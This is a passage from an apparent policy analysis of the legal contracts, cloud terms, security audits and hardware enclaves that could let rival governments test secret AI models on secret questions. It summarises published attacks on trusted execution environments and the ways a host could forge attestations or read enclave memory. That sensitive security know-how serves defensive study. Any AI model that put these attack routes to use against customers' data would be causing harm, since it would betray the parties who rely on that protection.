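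The same flexibility makes it impossible to limit what a person reveals in the way that output rules can cap how much an enclave leaks per run. Lawyers can edit a clean team's report, but not what its members say in casual conversation. An honest member may also reveal something by accident, for example by looking unsurprised when a colleague guesses a competitor's price.

Nobody can memorise a large model's weights, but a description of the model's design, or a training method that took months to find, might fit on one page. An expert who has read 200 secret test questions will forget most of the wording but could probably list the subjects, which may be more sensitive. The destruction clause applies only to files, so it doesn't cover what people remember.

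Merger lawyers use the twelve-month quarantine because clean team members can't forget what they have seen. It works because commercial information goes out of date, so last year's price is a poor guide to next year's bid. Some AI secrets might also lose their value within a year or so, since training methods change quickly. But a test question stays sensitive for as long as the evaluator uses it, so a quarantine would have to last until they retired the test. Knowledge of a weakness in a country's power grid could remain dangerous for much longer.

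### If the members were state officials

A quarantine for officials would have to cover more than pricing and sales. Someone who had examined a rival's model could not work on their own country's models, write tests for its AI programme or advise its intelligence services until the quarantine ended. Few people have the skills to evaluate an advanced model, so a government might lose some of its best specialists for a year after each test. Companies can often find out whether a competitor has moved someone into sales, but officials would find it hard to prove that they had complied because their next jobs may be secret.

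Quarantine also depends on members not talking. It stops them from using what they know in a new job, but they could still pass it on to an intelligence officer in an afternoon. A company employee who told the sales department a rival's prices would risk dismissal and could expose the company to fines or triple damages, whereas a government official might break the law at home by refusing to tell.

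The main difference between the two settings is the employer's incentive to keep the information contained. The clean team and the lawyers UnitedHealth paid were loyal to UnitedHealth, not to PacifiCare. The arrangement was acceptable because UnitedHealth wanted the government to approve the merger, and a misstep could have led to fines or lawsuits. Officials would be just as loyal to their employer, but a rival government would gain if they broke the rules, and no court would have power over it.

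Two governments could instead appoint outsiders, as merging companies do when they hire law firms and accountants. The outsiders might be experts from other countries or staff of an international body, with long contracts and a ban on later work for either government. They would have less reason to take sides, though they would still have home countries and could still be bribed or threatened. Both governments would need to agree on every member, and under a rule like Intertek's twelve-hour deadline, a government that replied late could let in someone it would have rejected.

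Another approach is to show people only secrets that are about to lose their value. Software could run the test, and the evaluator could then retire the questions whose results the two sides dispute. A joint team could read those questions and the model's answers and argue about what went wrong. Its members would remember the questions, but no future test would use them. They might still learn something about the model, so the developer would want to limit how many answers the team reads.

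## Contracts behind commercial confidential computing

A merger clean team relies almost entirely on its contract to protect the other side's files, because its members have read them. Confidential computing companies, which rent out enclaves, reduce the number of people their customers must trust. They still sign contracts to settle who may use a result, who must report a leak and who pays for one, because the hardware cannot settle these matters. Data clean room providers also use contracts for these purposes.

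A hospital that tests a developer's algorithm on a platform like EscrowAI deals with at least three firms: the platform company, the cloud company and the developer. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, requires the hospital to have a written contract with any "business associate", an outside firm that handles patient records on its behalf. In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed that this includes a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key to them, so encryption lowers the hospital's risk but doesn't remove the need for a contract.

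### What health-data contracts require

HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) offers wording that hospitals may copy or change. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) overlaps heavily with these provisions. It lists what a contract must contain when one organisation (the controller) has another (the processor) handle personal data for it.

**Permitted purpose.** A hospital that uses the HHS wording can either list the purposes it allows or refer to a separate service agreement, which is quicker but can be much vaguer. Under Article 28, the processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. An enclave can enforce much of this clause, because the hospital can rule out other uses of the records by releasing its decryption key only to one approved program. The contract then matters mainly for limiting how the results are used,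 since a vendor could, for example, put a report meant for quality control into its advertising.

**Re-identification.** The HHS wording does not ban identifying patients, because a business associate often receives their names anyway. HIPAA does require a ban in a data use agreement, a lighter contract that lets a hospital share records for research after removing names, street addresses and other direct identifiers. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact the patients. The hospital will rarely find out if an analyst working alone breaks that promise.

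**Audit.** The HHS wording requires the contractor to give the government access to its records, but does not require it to give the hospital the same access, so a hospital that wants to inspect its contractor has to negotiate that right. Article 28 gives customers the right to inspect in person or send an auditor, though large cloud companies usually offer outside auditors' reports instead of allowing every customer to inspect. Attestation can replace part of an audit, but it does not show how a company's staff manage keys or who can approve a new version of the code.

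**Breach notice.** A contractor must report any unauthorised use "of which it becomes aware". HIPAA allows up to 60 days after discovery, and HHS suggests the parties may want a stricter deadline. Under the GDPR, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. These deadlines help only if someone can detect the leak, and an attacker who reads an enclave's memory through a chip flaw may leave no trace in any log.

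**Termination and deletion.** The hospital can end the contract if it determines that the contractor has broken an important term. The contractor must then return or destroy the records, although HHS offers alternative wording that lets the contractor keep what it needs for its own management and legal duties. The hospital cannot easily check that no copies remain. An enclave reduces this problem because its memory key disappears when it shuts down, but the contract still has to cover the reports and anything staff saw while preparing the data.

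HHS leaves liability, insurance and governing law out of its wording. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, notes that the parties may add indemnification, a promise to cover the other side's losses. Indemnification only moves the cost from one party to the other. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns in a drafting note to its template *Business Associate Agreement* (2024) that regulators may still try to hold the hospital liable for its contractor's violations, however carefully it drafts the contract.

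### What cloud companies promise

The Nitro System is AWS's own design for isolating customers' programs. In the May 2026 version of its service terms, AWS states that its staff have no access to customers' content on Nitro machines and no technical means of getting it. Customers who cannot inspect the machines can hold AWS to this commitment. However, under its main customer agreement, AWS may use or disclose content when a law or binding government order requires it. AWS will notify the customer unless the law forbids it.

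Members of an AWS clean room may not use it to identify a person, unless the company that contributed the data permits it. The ban applies only to identifying people, so a developer would not break it by working out which subjects a test covers, nor would an evaluator by inferring how a model was built.

The ban also gives the other members little they can enforce, because AWS states that its agreement creates no rights for outsiders. If the newspaper worked out that Anna was the retailer's customer, AWS could suspend the newspaper, but the retailer could not sue under the newspaper's agreement with AWS. AWS leaves the members' dealings with one another to their own separate terms, "if any". Snowflake is more explicit and requires a company that joins a clean room through an account Snowflake manages for it to make all necessary agreements with the other members itself.

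Both providers forbid customers to reverse-engineer their software, and Snowflake adds that customers have no right to a copy of the underlying code. These terms are normal for commercial software, but they leave customers unable to check an attestation against the code. The clauses protect the providers' own technology, so a developer that wants to stop people from reconstructing its model needs a similar clause in its contract with them.

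Customers also have to judge whether the service is secure enough. Those with managed accounts confirm that Snowflake's commitments meet any security and privacy duties they have. When other companies supply products through its platform, Snowflake makes customers solely responsible for judging whether those products meet the customers' security needs, and refers security complaints to the supplier. Law360's *How Cos. Can Use Data Clean Rooms to Address Privacy* (2025) recommends negotiating for more, including rights to audit the provider and object to its subcontractors, and advance agreement on who owns the results. A large customer may get these terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard form.

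AWS can revise its standard agreement at any time by posting a new version. Under its earlier clean room terms, if one member asked AWS to delete its data from a shared dataset, AWS would delete every member's data from it. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that in July AWS replaced this with a narrower provision, under which it ends access to the content or deletes it from intermediate tables. The change may well be an improvement, since one member's request no longer empties the whole dataset. But the members had no vote on it, although they do vote on changes to their own project's settings.

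AWS can also terminate the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with a government's request. Neither side is liable for failures caused by war, embargoes or government orders. Customers must declare that they are not on sanctions and export-control lists, including the US Entity List. The American government added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to that list in January 2025. In AWS's Beijing region, customers contract with a Chinese company, Beijing Sinnet Technology. Two governments that ran matching tests in the US and China would therefore depend on different companies, each of which has to obey its own government.

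Most disputes with AWS go to arbitration, in a place that depends on the customer's country. In Brazil, India, Australia and several other countries, the parties must keep even the existence of the case secret. That weakens the threat to the provider's reputation, which customers often rely on when they cannot check its work.

### Who pays when an enclave fails

Researchers have shown that processor flaws can let an attacker copy data out of a running enclave. If a hospital's records and a developer's model were stolen this way, both the hospital and the developer would look for someone to compensate them.

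AWS supplies its services "as is", disclaims any warranty that customers' content will be secure, and accepts no liability for the value of that content. It also caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A hospital that spent $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, whatever its records or the model were worth. A customer could argue that the Nitro promise overrides the general disclaimer, because the service terms prevail where the two conflict. Even then, the cap would probably still apply.

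Customers in the EU have somewhat better terms, since AWS's exclusions and cap do not apply to its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But a flaw that nobody at AWS knew about is unlikely to count as either. For managed accounts, Snowflake limits each side's total liability to $50,000, apart from certain excluded claims. Its ordinary customers use clean rooms under their main Snowflake agreement instead.

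The chip maker usually has no contract with the hospital or the developer, because it sold the processor to the cloud company or a server manufacturer. Intel warns in its standard product notice that no product or component can be absolutely secure, and AMD gives a similar warning. The hospital and the developer could try to claim compensation from each other, but neither would have broken a promise. A platform company might have accepted more liability in a negotiated contract, but a start-up the size of BeeKeeperAI could not pay for the loss of a valuable model.

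Insurance can provide more money to pay claims against a small vendor, so customers often require it. It is less useful against attacks by governments. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many insurers also exclude losses from war.

So the owner of the secret bears most of the loss. The hospital may owe even more, because AWS's customers agree to defend the company against outsiders' claims over their use of the service, which could include a lawsuit by patients. Cloud companies have a reason for these terms, since one hardware flaw could expose thousands of customers at once, and no provider could cover the value of everything they had stored.

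AWS does make customers' liability unlimited in one case, which involves Diode, its service for moving data between computing regions with different security classifications. A customer that moves classified data to the wrong level must pay the full cost of cleanup. A government that used a commercial cloud for a classified AI test could therefore owe more for its own mistake than AWS would owe for losing the test.

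Snowflake's confidentiality clause is better suited to leaks, because both sides accept that money alone would not make up for disclosing a secret and that the injured side may seek a court order. An order to stop using leaked weights would help a developer more than $50,000 would, but only if the thief obeyed it.

### Fines, trade secrets and false promises

A company can face far more severe penalties under public law than under its contracts. Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a processor directly for breaching its duties, by up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1 billion. HHS can also penalise business associates directly. But the fines do not go to the hospital, and both systems require only reasonable protection, so a company that took proper care and fell victim to an unknown flaw might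 owe nothing. Data-protection law also covers only information about people, so it does not protect model weights or most test questions.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and an EU directive of the same year let the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who obtained or disclosed it improperly. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a developer could cite both an enclave and a confidentiality agreement as evidence.

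Both laws generally allow people to take apart a product they obtained lawfully, which is why contracts often ban reverse engineering. Without that clause, an evaluator that worked out a model's design from its answers could argue that it had done nothing improper. Courts can order a company to stop using a stolen secret and pay damages, which works if the company does business in the court's country. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is also a crime under American law, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, but prosecutors must first arrest the accused.

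Regulators can also act when a company's claims about its technology are false. In their 2024 post on clean rooms, FTC staff cited two settlements as examples, one of them with Snapchat. The company had told users that its messages disappeared, but the FTC alleged that recipients could easily keep them, for instance by opening them in other apps. In 2014 Snapchat settled without paying a fine, agreeing to stop misrepresenting its privacy features and to accept independent assessments for 20 years.

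The Zoom case is closer to confidential computing. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a meeting read its contents, but the FTC alleged that the company kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. The 2020 settlement required Zoom to set up a security programme and have it independently assessed every two years, and again there was no fine. An enclave company that falsely claimed it could not see its customers' data would risk the same charge.

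Neither settlement gave customers any money, and both came years after the claims began. But a company that breaks such an order can face large fines, so a second offence can cost much more than the first. In February 2025, the lawyers in Law360 expected the FTC to become less aggressive under new leadership, and noted that state attorneys general have similar powers.

The FTC has gone further in cases about location data, ordering X-Mode and InMarket to delete data they had collected without proper consent, along with products they had built from it, unless people consented or the companies removed identifying details. The equivalent in AI testing would be to make a developer delete any model it had trained on leaked test questions. A regulator could enforce this between companies, but between states someone would first have to prove what the model had learned from.

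### What could stand in for a court between states

No two rival governments are known to have signed contracts like these for an AI evaluation, so how one could be enforced is a matter of argument. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties that cannot rely on a court can exchange hostages. They can also divide a deal into steps small enough that each party always has more to lose from ending the relationship than it would gain by cheating. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to contracts between companies, for example where both invest in equipment that is useful only while they keep trading.

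In simplified form, a government has reason to keep its word if

p × (V + D) > G

where p is the chance that the other side discovers a breach, V is the value of continuing to cooperate, D is any deposit the cheat would lose, and G is what it would gain by cheating. Suppose stolen model weights are worth $5 billion to a rival and the chance of discovery is 20%. Then V and D together must exceed $25 billion, which no realistic arrangement would provide. If the hardware works and limits a cheat to a few facts worth $10 million, they need to exceed only $50 million.

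The technology therefore affects how well any substitute for a court can work, because enclaves and output rules reduce G and shared logs raise p. The table's middle column lists what each clause depends on in business, and the last column lists the most plausible replacement.

| Clause | What it depends on in business | Possible replacement between states |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Courts and regulators | Each government releases its key only to code both have approved |
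| No re-identification or reverse engineering | Courts, if anyone notices a breach | None that is reliable, so the output rules must do the work |
| Audit | The customer's bargaining power, or a regulator | Mutual inspections, or inspectors from a treaty body |
| Breach notice | Fear of fines | Logs that both governments can read |
| Liability and insurance | A company with assets | A deposit in a third country |
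| Termination and deletion | Courts, and the provider's control of accounts | Suspending access and destroying keys |
| Governing law | A court or arbitrator | A tribunal with members from both sides and from third countries |

Suspending access is the easiest to arrange, because each government can do it alone. But a government that has already learned what it wanted loses little when the tests stop. Suspension may also fail to restore cooperation. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding information it had been providing under the treaty. Russia lost that information, but inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Schelling's small steps would help with the first problem. The two governments could begin with older models and questions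 they were about to retire, then move on to more sensitive ones only after several tests without trouble.

Hostile states have used deposits before. In 1981 the United States and Iran set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution. Iran placed $1 billion in an account in the Netherlands to pay successful American claimants and promised to keep at least $500 million in it. It later let the balance fall below that level, and in 2000 the tribunal found that it had broken its promise. Even so, the account paid many claims that American companies would otherwise have struggled to collect. A similar deposit could not compensate for stolen weights, but it could cover smaller breaches of a testing agreement, such as an unauthorised extra run, if the two governments agreed in advance on a fixed payment for each.

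The tribunal has nine members, three chosen by each government and three from other countries. AWS's contract for Turkish customers uses a smaller version of this design, in which each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and an outside body chooses if they cannot agree. Most countries have signed a convention under which their courts enforce arbitration awards, but courts generally cannot seize property that a foreign government uses for official purposes. A tribunal between states could therefore decide what had happened, but without a deposit, payment would depend on the loser's willingness to pay.

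Breach notice would be especially hard to replace. A hospital's contractor that finds a flaw in an enclave has every reason to report it, but an intelligence service has a reason to keep it secret and use it. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the software and hardware flaws it finds or keep them for its own use, and other governments presumably make similar choices. A promise between states to report flaws would need an exception for intelligence work, which would leave out the flaws that matter most. Without that exception, each side would have to assume that the other was breaking the promise.

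A treaty body could inspect both sides and publish its findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, and it can report a country that breaks its obligations to the UN Security Council. For AI tests between the United States and China, reporting a violation to the Council would not lead to enforcement, because either country could veto it.

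## The cloud provider as a trusted third party

Clean rooms let companies work together without trusting each other, but they all have to trust the cloud provider that runs the machines. The provider's contract offers little protection if something goes wrong. AWS, for example, caps its liability at a year's fees. An enclave reduces how much customers must trust the provider, but the provider keeps several powers that a government could use.

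### What each side still relies on the provider for

In an ordinary clean room, the provider's computers decrypt both companies' data to run a query, so the newspaper and the retailer in the earlier example rely on the provider completely. In an enclave-based clean room, the hardware should hide the data from the provider, but the provider still owns the building, starts the servers and often runs the service that checks attestations. In algorithm validation, the data holder and the algorithm owner depend on the provider in the same ways.

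| | Ordinary clean room | Enclave-based clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Physical custody | Staff with access to the servers could copy readable data | The chip encrypts memory, but a skilled attacker with access to the server may defeat this |
| Firmware and control software | Customers must trust all of it | Customers should not need to trust it, but a flaw can change that |
| Attestation check | None | Often a service run by the provider or the chip maker |
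| Key management | The provider's systems use the keys to run queries | Customers can hold their own keys, or leave them in the provider's key store |
| Logs | The provider writes and keeps them | The provider or another company keeps them |
| Availability | The provider can stop the work | The provider can stop the work |
| Software updates | The provider can change the query software unseen | An update changes the measurement, but customers may be unable to tell what is new |
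| Chip maker's signing keys | Not needed | Every attestation depends on them |

Cloud companies control the firmware that starts their servers. AMD designed its enclaves on the assumption that this firmware might be hostile. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers disclosed a flaw in 2026 that let hostile firmware get around the enclaves' protection. A provider could have used it to read an enclave's memory and forge its attestations.

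Checking an attestation takes some expertise, so many customers leave it to a service. Nvidia runs one that compares signed measurements of the graphics processor and the surrounding enclave with reference values. Microsoft runs another for its Azure cloud. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) used Microsoft's service to check an enclave on an Azure machine, so Microsoft both hosted the machine and decided whether its attestation was valid. A dishonest provider in that position could approve a machine that should have failed the check.

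Both sides must also trust the chip maker. Nvidia puts a private signing key into each graphics processor at the factory. According to Sakurai, a processor's maker knows either its attestation key or the secret that key is derived from. Anyone who obtained either one could sign an attestation for an unprotected computer, and a developer or evaluator might then send that computer their decryption keys. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, claimed to have extracted one of Intel's enclave keys from a low-cost processor. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and recommended settings.

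### The audits of WhatsApp's private AI

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, cannot read them. To offer AI summaries of those messages, Meta has to run a language model on readable text. It does this in enclaves on its own servers, which use AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Meta wanted the system to keep messages private even from its own engineers with physical access to the servers. WhatsApp's users are in a similar position to an evaluator who sends secret questions to a model on the developer's machines.

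Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how six consultants examined the design, the servers and the source code over four weeks in February 2025 and found 28 issues. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. Trail of Bits discussed the main lessons in an April 2026 article, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The table covers the eight high-severity issues.

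| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded some settings after the chip had measured it | Run harmful code behind a valid attestation | The enclave accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their values |
| The enclave accepted an unmeasured description of the hardware from the host | Read messages or keys from memory | A new start-up program checks the description's fingerprint |
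| Attestations did not include a random number from the phone | Break in once, then run a fake server indefinitely | Each attestation includes the phone's random number |
| The phone accepted the firmware's own claim about its security patches | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as current | The phone checks the claim against AMD's signed certificate |
| Servers did not check the graphics processors' attestations | Process messages on an unprotected graphics processor | The enclave checks them before the service starts |
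| The phone did not check which part of the public software log an entry came from | Run software that researchers watching the log might miss | The phone accepts only certain parts of the log |
| The phone accepted any genuine AMD chip, including those outside Meta's control | Use a chip that someone had physically broken into | Partly fixed: Meta publishes a fingerprint of each chip's certificate |
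| Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's software from source code | Hide harmful code in an approved program | Partly fixed: more of the code is open, but a full rebuild is still impossible |

Several of these flaws arose because the system did not check something that came from outside the enclave. An attacker could have changed the settings or the hardware description without invalidating the attestation, because the chip measured neither. Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws lay in how Meta built the system, not in the idea of enclaves, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

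The article claims that Meta patched all eight vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy, but Hess and colleagues classify two of them as only partly resolved. Outsiders still depend on Meta in both cases, because they can't confirm where a chip has been or exactly what the software contains. Of the 28 issues overall, Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. Those eight were all low severity or informational. For example, the system does not hide the length of the model's responses. Meta considers the impact low, which seems right for message summaries, but in an AI test, answer lengths could help the host guess which questions the model had refused.

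NCC Group, another security company, reviewed the same service in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, report 21 findings from 115 person-days of work. One of the most notable, which is not in Trail of Bits' list, was that the host could have attached extra network connections to the enclave, through which private data could have leaked. Meta fixed this and 15 other findings. Two skilled teams produced different lists, which suggests that a single audit will miss things. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must still trust Meta to keep harmful code out of the software they cannot inspect, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with the two outside companies that help run the service.

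### NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for phones, sending requests too demanding for the device to models in Google's data centres. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system between April and September 2025 and found 11 issues, none rated above medium. Two of the three medium issues could have let an attacker overload parts of the system, and the third could have allowed a request to be linked to a user by its timing. Google was working on fixes when NCC published its summary.

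These results look better than Meta's, but NCC did not review Google's AMD-based enclave platform or the phone apps that use the service. Several of WhatsApp's worst flaws were in how Meta had set up its AMD enclaves and how the phone checked them, so NCC's review is weak evidence about flaws of that kind at Google. The consultants also lacked permission to inspect certain deployment settings directly, so they relied on Google to show them its systems by screen share. They gave more than 370 connections to other Google services only a light check.

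Google also keeps more control over the attestation check than Meta does. A central system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a signed pass, which the rest of the service accepts instead of checking the hardware evidence itself. Google could make Borg Prime issue a false pass to a modified server that copied users' data. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design strongly protects users from a rogue employee but not from a decision by Google "as a whole organization". They consider this unavoidable, partly because Google designs and builds the chips that run its models, and they know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google left out.

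At the time of the review, only auditors given internal access by Google could check whether someone had compromised the system. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. For a phone user, a company's reputation and occasional audits may be enough. A rival government would worry that the whole organization might act against it, a case the design does not cover.

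### Physical attacks on server enclaves

In autumn 2025 academic researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the enclaves used in servers.

| Attack | Access required | What it put in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Direct physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | The secrecy of Intel's SGX enclaves and their attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Direct physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | The secrecy and integrity of SGX enclaves, and their attestation keys |
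| TEE.fail | Direct physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, and attestation of Nvidia graphics processors |

SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's attestation was affected because it relies on an enclave in the main processor. An attacker who obtains attestation keys can do damage beyond one machine by using them to pass off a computer they control as a secure enclave.

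Intel said in response to the DDR4 research that such attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but noted that a mode on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report by several of the Battering RAM researchers. AMD does sometimes go further, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another weakness that required physical access.

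According to Wombatech (2025), Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and none of the three chip makers states the exclusion prominently. Wombatech also says that many companies that use enclaves make incorrect public claims about them. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and said the software defences the researchers recommended would probably be expensive. Sakurai argues that a full remedy requires new memory-encryption hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic.

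Locked and guarded buildings are a reasonable defence for most customers of a large cloud company. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail was published, Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks on WhatsApp's service unlikely, provided that phones accepted only Meta's own machines. But guards don't protect customers from the guards' own employer, so they would not reassure a developer whose model weights sat in a rival state's data centre.

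### When a government gives the orders

A cloud provider may have to obey its government even if it would never attack its customers on its own initiative. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider must hand over data in its possession, custody or control, including data on servers abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret.

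In an ordinary clean room, an order for data could produce readable customer lists. With an enclave, the provider might have only encrypted files to hand over, so a government would have to demand more, such as running a modified program, approving a false attestation or letting officials work on the server. American courts have not settled how far they can make a company alter its products. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

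A customer that checked attestations itself would notice a modified program, because the measurement would change. It probably wouldn't notice physical tampering or a false attestation signed with the chip maker's own key.

Meta and Google both give some tasks to other companies so that no single firm can identify a user. For WhatsApp, Fastly relays encrypted requests, which hides users' IP addresses from Meta, and Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software. Google uses both companies to hide IP addresses. Anderson and colleagues note that Google and one of these companies could still identify users by working together, and think a court order is the most likely cause. They expect Google's plans for attestation to make even such cooperation detectable.

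But Meta, Google, Fastly, Cloudflare, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Dividing the work among them makes it harder for the companies to collude in private, but one government has authority over all of them, so a Chinese evaluator would gain little from the division. An American developer would have the same problem with a Chinese cloud and Chinese chips.

### Proving whose machine it is

Attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not who has it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that attestation should also prove that the machine is in a trusted data centre. In Sakurai's scheme, the servers' owner signs a certificate for each chip's unique number. The customer compares that number with the one in the attestation, so an attacker can't substitute their own machine. The extra check took about five milliseconds. If a machine is sold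 or compromised, the owner can withdraw its certificate at once, without waiting for the chip maker.

Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has the provider vouch for the machine through a separate security module. Sakurai reports that this is slower, taking roughly a third to half a second. AMD can issue each cloud company its own key for signing attestations. Hess and colleagues advised Meta against this because an insider could extract the company's key from one compromised chip that never appeared in any log.

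These checks require almost no resources, but they assume that the owner is honest. Sakurai's scheme does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* assumes that the provider will not attack its hardware. A developer could use such a check to reject a server in unknown hands, but the registered owner could still attack the server. Two governments could each sign certificates for the chips in a jointly guarded server, so that either could withdraw its approval.

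### A neutral host or joint guards

*Attestable Audit* recommends that the host be a neutral party with no incentive to attack either side. Commercial tests often lack a neutral host. Google, for instance, was both model owner and cloud host in the 2026 test of a Gemini model. Two states would also have to agree on the host's country, because its government could give the company orders. That country would need an intelligence service that both sides trusted not to spy on the test, and a data centre with advanced chips. A neutral host that ran many tests would become an attractive target for other governments.

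The two sides could also guard the machine together. Hess and colleagues recommended physical protections to Meta that would suit this arrangement. Security staff and outside reviewers would inspect new hardware on arrival, watch its installation, and lock it in an enclosure with numbered seals that show tampering. The server would keep the keys that prove its identity only in temporary memory, and opening the enclosure would cut the power, erasing them. Reviewers would then have to investigate before anyone could put the machine back into service.

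Two governments could each apply their own seals and post their own guards. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week, so one post per side would need about ten guards in total, plus technicians. The governments would also need to agree on when a guard may stop someone from repairing the server.

Seals and guards do not help if someone altered the hardware before it arrived. The governments could buy ten identical servers, choose one by lot for the test, and let experts from both sides take the others apart. If someone had altered only one, there would be a 10% chance that the test used it. If someone had altered all ten, the experts would have nine chances to find out. An AI server with eight graphics processors costs several hundred thousand dollars, so ten could cost a few million, which a government can afford. The experts might still miss a change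 inside a chip.

### Chips from two makers and keys in two hands

Repeating a test on a second maker's chips, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, makes a false score easier to detect but also gives an adversary a second chance to steal the secrets. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of breaking each maker's enclave, and that these chances are independent. It would have to break both for a false score to go unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.25%, but it could steal the secrets by breaking either one, which has a probability of 9.75%.

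The chances are not really independent, either. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, and a host with custody of both machines could attack both. Pairing an AMD or Intel processor with an Nvidia graphics processor in one server doesn't provide a second line of defence, because Nvidia's attestation depends on the AMD or Intel chip. The extra run also costs about as much as the original, and engineers may have to adapt the software. The enclaves themselves add little to the cost. In Nvidia's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, they cut output by 1% to 7.5%.

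Splitting a key removes the need to trust the provider's key store. The parties can divide the key into random-looking pieces that add up to it, as the three banks did with their payment figures. Each party sends its piece to the enclave only after checking the attestation, and the enclave adds the pieces together.

In an AI test, the developer and the evaluator can each hold the whole key to their own secret, so splitting a key is most useful for things they share, such as an encrypted record of the run. With a split key, either party can block access by withholding or losing its piece. They could give a third party a piece and let any two of the three recover the key, but then the third party could help one side open the record without the other.

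Once the enclave has assembled the key, splitting the key no longer protects it from someone who can read the enclave's memory. Secure multi-party computation among independent providers would prevent this exposure. Anderson and colleagues consider it infeasible for now because running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computing than the simple tasks the method can handle.

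### Checking attestations without the provider

Each side can check attestations itself instead of relying on a service run by Microsoft or Nvidia. *TrustMee* makes this easier by sending the checking program along with the evidence, so the recipient does not need separate software for every type of chip. The recipient runs the program in isolation, in case it is malicious. But an isolated program can still give a wrong result, so a government would probably write its own or study the code closely.

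If the developer keeps its program secret and offers automated audits of the code instead, as *Attestable Audit* proposes, the auditing software must be open to inspection. Otherwise, the other side would have to trust whoever supplied that software's expected measurement. A developer could also run many audits and disclose only the favourable results, so the other side should specify the audits in advance.

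For software that does not have to stay secret, Hess and colleagues recommend publishing the source code, along with tools that let researchers run the enclave on an ordinary cloud service and compare its measurement with the public log. They also want Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a new version and releasing it. Meta still has trouble rebuilding its software, which shows that solving this problem can take a large company a long time.

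Two governments could require that no new version run until both had rebuilt and checked it. This would prevent surprise changes but delay security fixes. Hess and colleagues want a service like WhatsApp's to install AMD's firmware patches immediately and leave evidence that outsiders can check afterwards. An AI test does not have to run every day, so the governments could pause testing until both had approved the patch.

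## The 2026 test of a Gemini model on secret prompts

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small commercial language models, on questions that Google could not see. The testers could not see the model's weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions. Both tests ran in an enclave on Google's cloud.

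### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in which neither side risked confidential material. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran it in 2024 with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Anthropic used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of its own model, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test.

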